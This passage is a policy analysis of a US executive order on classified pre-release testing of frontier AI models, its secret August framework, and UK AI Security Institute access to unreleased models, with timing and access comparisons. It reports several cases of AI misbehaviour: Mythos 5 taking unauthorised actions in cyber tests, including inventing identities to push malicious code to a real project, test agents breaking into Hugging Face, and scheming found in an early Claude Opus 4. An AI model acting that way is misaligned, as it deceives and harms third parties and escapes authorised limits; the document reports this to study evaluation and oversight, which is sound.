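Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The review covers models above a certain threshold, each known as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon.

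It isn't quite clear whether the director only decides how capable a model must be to count or also decides which models qualify. The sentence about the director's determination follows one about setting the threshold, so a strict reading covers only the first, and the order assigns nobody to do the second. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets the order to mean that the director does both. That reading seems more workable, since few people outside the NSA will know the tests.

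Developers can't look up the threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects that developers of models with strong hacking skills will have to ask the government whether they are covered. By contrast, the EU's AI Act has public criteria for classifying AI systems, as the law firm Cooley notes.

The order provides for government access to models that are already covered, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. A developer without clearance can't run a classified test on its own, so either the NSA gets some access before the review begins, or officials judge from the developer's own scores. Developers can ask whether a model is covered while it is still "under development", but the order doesn't specify how officials would decide.

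The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order's definition. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers, but the order gives it no role, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out. However, the agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST, who is also CAISI's acting director, so CAISI isn't entirely excluded.

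### How to count the 30 days

A developer can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so a company that offers three days is still acting within it. Any 30 consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest review under the order is about as long as the EU Code's 20 business days.

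The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which can come weeks before the public release. Press reports often count them from the public release instead. The difference would have mattered for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partners from 7 April but not to the public. A full review could have started on 8 March under the order's text, but would never have started if it depended on a public launch date.

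This improves on testing a model that partners already have, but the order leaves room to dispute when the review period starts. Latham & Watkins notes that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners". A company might argue that a few contractors or early customers don't count as partners, and start the review period later. The developer's own staff can also use the model for months before the period starts, because internal use isn't a release.

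The order also lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The provision's stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so early access is partly a head start for defenders.

Government access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will leak, steal or misuse the model. A strict term on use would stop the NSA from conducting its own hacking operations with a model it had received for testing. The order leaves the wording of these terms to the framework.

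### The clause against licensing

Under its final provision, Section 3 cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new or existing law authorising it, and the order cites no such law.

The clause limits only what "this section" authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers other laws give to agencies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models using powers it claimed under other laws. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. They probably didn't contradict its legal text, but the think tank has a point about their effect, because a company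 invited to a voluntary review has to consider what else the government might do if it declines.

### The abandoned draft and its 90 days

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives. He cancelled the ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web. Politico published a leaked draft the next day. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) both describe the signed text as nearly identical to the draft.

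The main change cut the review from a maximum of 90 days to 30. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, says in its summary *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* that industry representatives had argued 90 days would slow down releases.

EDUCAUSE says the 90-day review would have been voluntary, but The Next Web says it would have been mandatory and given the government formal powers to evaluate models. EDUCAUSE is more likely to be right, because nobody comparing the texts closely would call them nearly identical if one of them forced companies to submit their models. The confusion may come from arguments inside the administration. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites one source who said that some people pushed for a mandatory framework, while Trump's adviser David Sacks secured a voluntary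 one and the shorter period.

Losing 60 days matters most because it limits how much of a model's development the government can see. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its next major model after GPT-5.6, on 3 September. A 90-day review of Astra would have opened on 5 June, before even the limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI was still training Astra that summer, so reviewers would probably have started on an unfinished version, or OpenAI would have had to finish the model and then wait to release it. Developers understandably objected, but reviewers who started in June could also have watched Astra's hacking ability grow.

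### What is known of the August framework

The 60 days ran out on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been ready on time but didn't describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials presented the framework to those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it. A month later, Axios reported that companies were essentially relying on memory.

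Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. Several of them told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. A covered model must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies, "you know what I mean".

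This definition differs in kind from the order's, which depends on a score in a hacking test. It may be broader, since a model could pose a national security risk through biology alone. Or the classified threshold may still determine which models are covered, and the officials may have left it out of a document they were showing to people without clearances.

Axios also reports that the models would be kept in "high-security environments" during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". The report doesn't make clear whose employees these are. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the line seems to mean the developer's own staff. If so, this would be an unusual limit on internal use, though it would last at most 30 days.

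The line could also refer to government employees. This reading fits the order better, since the order calls for insider-risk and cybersecurity terms to govern the government's access. A developer would also want secure storage with logs before giving several agencies access to its most valuable product. If this reading is right, the developer's staff could keep using the model as before. Axios doesn't report whether the secure environment belongs to the government or the company, so it's unclear whether the testers hold the weights.

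Various officials will carry out the review, with no single office or agency in charge. That could bring in more kinds of expertise, as the government specialists who helped test o1 did in 2024, but it also makes it harder for a company to know whom to call or who is responsible for a delay. Three days after the briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), companies still didn't know how long a review would take or what the government hoped to learn from it. In September, Axios' sources still didn't know how to approach the government or who would examine the models.

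### Why officials might want models late

Axios reports that at the 4 August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible rather than at an early stage. It gives no reason, but there are several good ones.

Results from a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to the version the public gets. The early o1 made faulty tool calls, so its scores may not have held for the released version. Developers also change or abandon many early versions, so reviewing them could waste scarce experts' time. A model submitted late spends fewer days on government systems, which gives thieves less time to steal it. Companies can refuse to take part, so they will probably submit more models if the review fits their launch schedules.

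But the preference for late-stage models conflicts with the 30-day period. To give reviewers a full month with the final version, a developer must hold back a finished model, which is expensive in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks.

Late submission also limits what the government can learn about a model's earlier development. Suppose a developer begins training a model in January and starts using a checkpoint to work on the company's own code in April. In June it finds that the model deceives its users, and retrains it. On 20 August it gives the government a nearly final version, and on 1 September it releases the model to partners. The reviewers have 12 days to measure how well the August version hacks. They don't learn whether the April version could already hack as well or what the company's staff used it for, and they may never hear about the deception found in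 June.

When Apollo Research reported scheming in an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had time to correct the fault in training. If a reviewer finds such a fault ten days before launch, retraining would take too long, so the reviewer can realistically hope only for an extra filter or a delay. Reviewers who see only the corrected model also can't compare it with the earlier version to check how well the correction worked.

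Companies could fill some of these gaps by supplying older checkpoints, training records and internal test results along with the final model. No reported part of the framework forbids this, and under the order, some contact is expected while a model is under development. But discussing whether a model is covered does not replace testing it, and companies have been told what officials prefer.

According to Axios, the framework also has no process for public reporting of incidents that a model causes before its release. The omission is conspicuous because earlier in the year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review of a launch candidate would come too late to prevent such an incident.

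### The review of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra underwent the first publicly confirmed review after the framework was completed. Sam Altman told Axios that the administration had examined the model before release, which he called a "productive process" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He stressed that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it".

Astra is the sort of model that the order was written for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra built a complete attack on a hardened web browser that ran commands on the host computer, and scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI found signs that the test might have been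 contaminated, so it built a new one from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra discovered and used two others that nobody had reported.

Altman's remarks and OpenAI's announcements do not specify how long the government's review lasted, which version was reviewed or which agencies were involved. If officials began after the briefing on 4 August, they had at most 29 days before Altman spoke on 2 September. They may have started earlier under CAISI's agreement with OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the NSA formally designated Astra a covered model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, describes the company's own tests and safeguards but does not mention the government's review.

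OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials had not raised anything the company needed to change. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this is weaker than it sounds, because the order doesn't give officials the power to approve or reject a model. Officials may have found nothing serious, run out of time, or seen problems they didn't think they could ask a company to fix.

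On 28 August, six days before the release, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It had paused the run while it tightened security. Reviewers could learn little from the launch version about what that run would produce.

### The argument over secrecy

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer be a good measure of hacking ability. Tests that use unpatched flaws would also help attackers. Even publishing the threshold alone could reveal which abilities worry the agency most.

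These arguments apply to the benchmark, which the order classifies, but they are much weaker for the framework, a set of procedures that the order leaves unclassified. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified doesn't mean the administration will "broadcast" something to everyone, which is true but isn't a reason to withhold the framework. A commentary in Semafor offers a more interesting partial defence, which is that the government hasn't yet worked out a finished system to hide. The missing definitions support this. Still, a short and vague document would be as easy to publish as a long one, and publishing it would let outside researchers help work out the missing parts.

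Critics hold a range of political views. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook known only to tech companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects the closed process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach, according to Nolan. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders won't know the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result.

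The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. It imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic one, or delaying one company's model while a competitor backed by the president's family goes ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Its stronger point is that if the process is secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were playing favourites. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court.

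### Developers outside the room

Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Companies that weren't invited to the August briefing have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, as Semafor pointed out. Those that attended know roughly what a review involves, and three of them helped to shape it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. Many less advanced companies will probably fall outside the framework, which spares them the work but gives them no way to show customers that the government has looked at their models.

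Nolan reports that some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, fear customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", and that they don't know whether they could submit a model for review. Others see an advantage in avoiding the review, because they face fewer obstacles without it as they try to catch up.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can add filters to a closed model after release or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once people have downloaded an open model, the developer can't take it back, so testing before release matters more. The framework is reportedly written to avoid restricting open models after release, but that doesn't explain why it leaves them out beforehand. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to send them to the NSA, but that is no reason to exclude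 American ones. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to the Daily Signal (2026), a conservative news site.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. The framework was still secret on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as unknown whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments. There is no sign that the White House has published or amended it since. Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord on 29 September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

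## British access to unreleased models

Nearly every model that UK AISI is known to have tested before release came from an American company, so Britain's access depends heavily on whether the US government lets those companies share their models abroad. The institute has no legal right to test the models. It relies on promises that companies made at a summit in November 2023, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt its access.

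### What companies promised at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Park summit produced two agreements. The Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI safety, had 28 signatories, including the United States and China. Separately, 11 countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Jowitt, in *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*, adds Amazon and Microsoft to the companies. He also lists China as a backer of the testing agreement, but he conflates the two agreements, and China probably signed only the Declaration.

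A promise to collaborate, like the later American memoranda, doesn't specify which version of a model testers get or how long they can use it. A company could argue that it had kept the promise even if it first let officials try a finished model on the afternoon before launch.

Britain also had to find people to do the testing. When the institute's chair joined the government in June 2023, the department responsible for technology had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In the first months after Bletchley, the institute would have had few people able to examine a model, even if a company was eager to share one.

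The institute had little access to unreleased models at first. The Chancellor announced in the 2024 Budget that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, but the progress report that May still didn't name the model. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything like early access, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. If that was right, the unnamed model was probably one of DeepMind's.

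The institute gave a more positive account, saying it had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before deployment and would share more later. This doesn't contradict Politico's report, since a company can spend months discussing how testing might work without providing any access.

The institute's first technical results, also published in May 2024, came from models that were already public, so it hadn't needed the Bletchley promises to get them. In April it had tested the models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, how well they acted on their own, and the strength of their safeguards, which even basic jailbreaks could get past.

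### The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first well-documented British test of a named model before its release came in June 2024, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the model card, the institute tested a "near-final" version and shared its results with the American institute. The two institutes had agreed in April to work together, so American officials could learn about an unreleased American model from British testers before the American institute signed its own agreements with developers in August.

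It is less clear how much the testers could do with this version. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, concluded that the institute had "only got maximally shallow access", meaning roughly what a customer would get. The post argued that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had granted any, and noted that the model card describes the techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal.

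The first reason is weak, because developers leave a lot out of these documents. For example, the institutes' own report on the October upgrade revealed US AISI's access to a helpful-only version. The second reason is better. If Anthropic did not share its methods for avoiding refusals, the British testers would have had to write their own jailbreaks, and they did write one for the June version at some point. The criticism is plausible, but it remains an inference.

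The post contrasts Anthropic with DeepMind, which had let external testing groups turn its safety filters down or off. That would have been an advantage, though the passage the post quotes doesn't identify the groups as governments.

### Agreements without legal force

No British law obliges a company to share a model with the institute. In May 2024 the institute's chair defended the government's decision not to legislate yet, arguing that regulating too early or too broadly could damage innovation. The government would first build up its ability to measure the risks.

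Britain has since signed memoranda of understanding with individual developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These are voluntary and, unlike the American testing agreements, public. They cover public services and economic growth as well as cooperation with the institute. Neither company's memorandum sets a minimum testing period or entitles the institute to a particular version of a model. If more detailed terms exist, they haven't been published.

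A developer can therefore choose what to share and when, and it can ignore what the testers find. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) called it "laudable" that companies allow such testing, but argued that the testing is limited if testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company has "no obligation to listen to them". The article accepted that OpenAI's updated safeguards for GPT-5.5 might be robust, but objected to a system in which the public has to take a company's word for that.

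The voluntary approach has some merit. By 2025 companies were giving the AI Security Institute unfinished safeguards, helpful-only models and a view of their monitoring systems, though some tests of the models themselves lasted a week or less. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems studied over two years, a figure not limited to unreleased ones. A law could make a company hand over a model, but it would be harder to draft one that made engineers answer questions every day or build special configurations on request, which is the kind of help that made the 2025 work productive.

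A law could still set a minimum level of access and leave anything beyond it to companies' goodwill. Without such a law, the institute cannot compel a company to keep sharing if it decides to stop, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release. The model succeeded Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had briefly placed under export controls in June. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

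In its announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This restriction doesn't quite explain why a government tester couldn't examine the model. As Ticong points out, Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations after a US review, and the British institute was still allowed to test it.

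Those tests were cyber evaluations that UK AISI had run with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, it recorded a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

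Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. The pause might have contributed to the decision on Mythos 5.1, which came weeks later, but that is speculation. Anthropic's public statement points to coordination with Washington.

The incident also gave outsiders a good reason to want access to the new model. In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI had seen the earlier model misbehave in its own tests, so it was unusually well placed to check whether the improvement was real.

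It could not have done this properly with the public version, Claude Fable 5.1. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but it blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that vetted Mythos users can do.

### The White House asks to go first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Politico's account, as relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

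The coverage differs on which models were involved. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. Kelly also writes that the institute "won't be granted access" to the new models, which is stronger than a request to wait. These models had been out for two days when the story appeared. If the request covered them, it must have reached the companies earlier, and the British testers had already missed the chance to test them before release.

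A senior administration official gave Politico two justifications: the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were American. The official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every extra organisation that holds a version without safeguards is another place it could leak from, and a few days' head start lets American agencies begin repairs. But Britain is a close ally whose testers had been handling such models for two years, so the added risk was probably small.

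The claim of a settled policy is harder to reconcile with events. UK AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June launch and tested GPT-5.6 before its general release in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, the day that model launched, has sections on the institute's evaluations of alignment and monitorability (how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour). This testing would fit the policy if American testers had gone first each time, but not if the policy was to keep unreleased models from Britain altogether.

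A government that tests second can still lose most of the available time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 20 days before launch. If the American and British governments both start immediately, each has 20 days. If Britain has to wait while the Americans test for 14 days, it has six. A full 30-day American review under Executive Order 14409 would leave Britain no time unless the company delayed the launch. Testing in turn also means the two institutes can't compare methods and results as they work, as they could in the joint tests of 2024.

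The request is fairly well established. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September, so unnamed officials on both sides have now acknowledged the request. The White House did not reply formally to either outlet, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The companies' response to the request is less certain. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as evidence.

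A request from the Office of the National Cyber Director seems to have had no more legal force than the promises made at Bletchley. But OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to take it more seriously, because they had much more to fear from displeasing the US government than from displeasing the British government. The June export controls on Anthropic's models had applied to all foreign nationals, including British government scientists.

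### The reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by the time of publication, so the reversal was less well confirmed than the original request.

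Reuters gives no official reason for the change but interprets it as a softer stance on international safety work. It notes that two days earlier, the president's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls the news "a big win for the UK" and reports that Britain was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. This article too relies on the Telegraph, so it is not independent confirmation. The word "ban" in its title is too strong for what Politico had described as a request.

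Even if the Telegraph was right, the change only removed an American objection and did not oblige Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1 or any later model. It is also unclear whether the US government gave up on testing first or only stopped asking companies to delay British access.

About a month later, UK AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so Britain had access again, at least to OpenAI's models. The policy may not have changed, however, because the September request would have allowed a British test once the Americans had finished theirs.

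### Timing of the GPT-6.2 Astra test

Between 10 and 13 November, UK AISI ran its tests on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The known testing began seven days before release and ended on a Friday, leaving one working day before the Tuesday launch. The institute may have received the model before testing began.

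At least one private tester, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, started well before that. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records access from 26 October, 22 days before the launch, to several versions of one checkpoint with different safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with its classifiers off rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. If a tester had found the same fault on 13 November, OpenAI would have had only four days to correct it before the launch.

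### What happened on the Zero Energy range

The British test used a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network that a model has to break into by itself. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route deliberately left for models to find, and it follows many standard defensive practices.

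GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, though more time or different prompts might have helped.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

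An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The headlines mostly reported GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared that time with the five months that people spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those people were building the network, not attacking it.

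Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that the model's true success rate on this particular network is above roughly three in four, but they don't show that it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed in twelve independent runs in a row about one time in 20 (0.78^12).

The institute could learn this much in four days because it had done the slow work beforehand. The runs needed no human help, and the institute must have carried out several at once, because twelve of this length would not fit into four days one after another. But it had expected the range to remain a useful test for longer. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time. Now that both Astra models succeed every time, the range can distinguish them only by speed and cost.

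### Safeguards off and a head start

UK AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which was the right choice for measuring ability. In the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in public use. OpenAI told the Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-deployment version, and that the model launched with tighter safeguards for riskier cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access.

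The result still matters for the public version because someone may get past its safeguards, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also lets some approved security professionals use a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra, though it monitors them.

The result is harder to interpret because a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Nobody had planted a route for them, but the error gave them part of one. Although they had no login details, they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do once inside than of whether they can get in.

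That second stage is important in its own right, because real intruders often get their foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password. Still, the error weakens the institute's conclusion that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. An attack that starts from a foothold isn't quite end-to-end. OpenAI had other grounds for the rating, which it had already published in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the launch.

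Zero Energy also had no security team watching and responding, only automated security controls. In a real company, someone might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours running experiments on the network and shut off the machines involved. The models might also have hidden their activity better if they had needed to. The test therefore can't show whether they would avoid detection or keep their access for long.

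Other features of the range could have made the task easier or harder. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to search through. Internet access was off throughout, so the models couldn't look anything up or repeat what Mythos 5 had done to an outside project.

UK AISI thinks the results are "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That seems right for this range under these conditions, since more time or better tools could only reveal further ability. It isn't right for attacks on a live company, because the range had no defenders and gave the models a head start, which both made success more likely. The institute plans to separate the two stages in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

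The public learned of the results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience straight away. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it expects to test other developers' frontier models too. For a fair comparison with the Astra models, those developers would have to let the institute switch off their cyber safeguards as well.

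## How the cases compare in depth and timing

UK AISI's known testing of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, while its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 ran from May to August. Most other government tests are hard to compare with either because the companies and institutes published little about them. In the table, "not disclosed" means the main published accounts leave the detail out.

| Case (government testers) | Version | Interface | Safeguards | Information supplied | Length of access | Start before release | Results published |
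|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (UK) | Near-final | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (US, UK) | Pre-release | Queries | On; US also had a helpful-only version | Not disclosed | "Limited period" | Not disclosed | Full report, four weeks after release |
| o1, December 2024 (US, UK) | Early | Queries | Some missing | Not disclosed | "Limited period" | Not disclosed | Full report, 13 days after release |
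| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 (US, UK) | Checkpoints and launch candidates | API | Off for some evaluators | Not disclosed | At most three weeks | Not disclosed | Subjects only |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (US, UK) | Unspecified snapshot | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Redacted capabilities report promised | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Subjects only |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 (US, UK) | Prototypes and later versions | Queries and live classifier scores | From none to full | Design, known weaknesses, content rules | Ongoing | Before and after release | Company summary |
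| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 (UK) | Prototypes | Queries and monitors' reasoning | Selectively off | Design, misuse policy | May to August | About two to three months | Company summary |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (US) | Early access, then released product | Not disclosed | On in released product | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Company summary |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (UK) | "An early snapshot" | API | Not disclosed | Company's test tool | At most seven days | Seven days | Summary in system card |
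| CAISI agreements, May 2026 (US) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; may be classified | Often reduced or removed | Not disclosed | No stated minimum | Before and after release | Number of tests only |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (US, UK) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | On | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Some weeks | Company summary |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 (US) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
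| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 (UK) | Pre-release | Queries, monitor's reasoning, classifier results | On for jailbreak tests | Exact wording of rules | Several rounds | Not disclosed | Summary in system card |
| GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 (US) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; order allows 30 days | Not disclosed | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (UK) | No access | – | – | – | – | – | – |
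| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 (UK) | Pre-release | Not disclosed | Cyber safeguards off | Not disclosed | Four days of known testing | Seven days | Full report, two weeks after release |

The table omits OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber because almost every entry for them would be "not disclosed". It also omits Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided against a general release of that model, so there is no launch date from which to measure how early government access began.

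Anthropic ran no new pre-deployment evaluations with governments for Opus 4.1. ITPro overlooks this when it calls Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model for which UK AISI was left out of pre-release testing.

### Against the access levels and the 20 days

None of the tests of a model's abilities demonstrably reached AL1, the lowest level that Charnock and colleagues propose. The tests of o3 and o4-mini came closest. OpenAI's evaluators collectively had checkpoints, launch candidates and versions without protections, but none of them had o3 for 20 business days. The tests of o1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had at most some elements of AL1.

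Too little information is public to assign a level to the tests of ChatGPT agent and Fable 5, or to the American reviews of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The May 2026 agreements could fit any level. NIST describes only one kind of access, to models with reduced or removed safeguards, which falls under AL1.

The work on safeguards went deeper, but no case reached AL3. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI for GPT-5.6 supplied live classifier results, which belong to AL2. AL2 also includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which neither company mentions giving to the institutes.

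Only the safeguard work clearly lasted more than 20 business days, and it covered a series of prototypes rather than one finished system. UK AISI had five working days with Sonnet 4.5 and is known to have spent four testing GPT-6.2 Astra. According to a list that miclchen compiled with Claude's help and spot-checked, UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days, and CAISI had a one-week window for each. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

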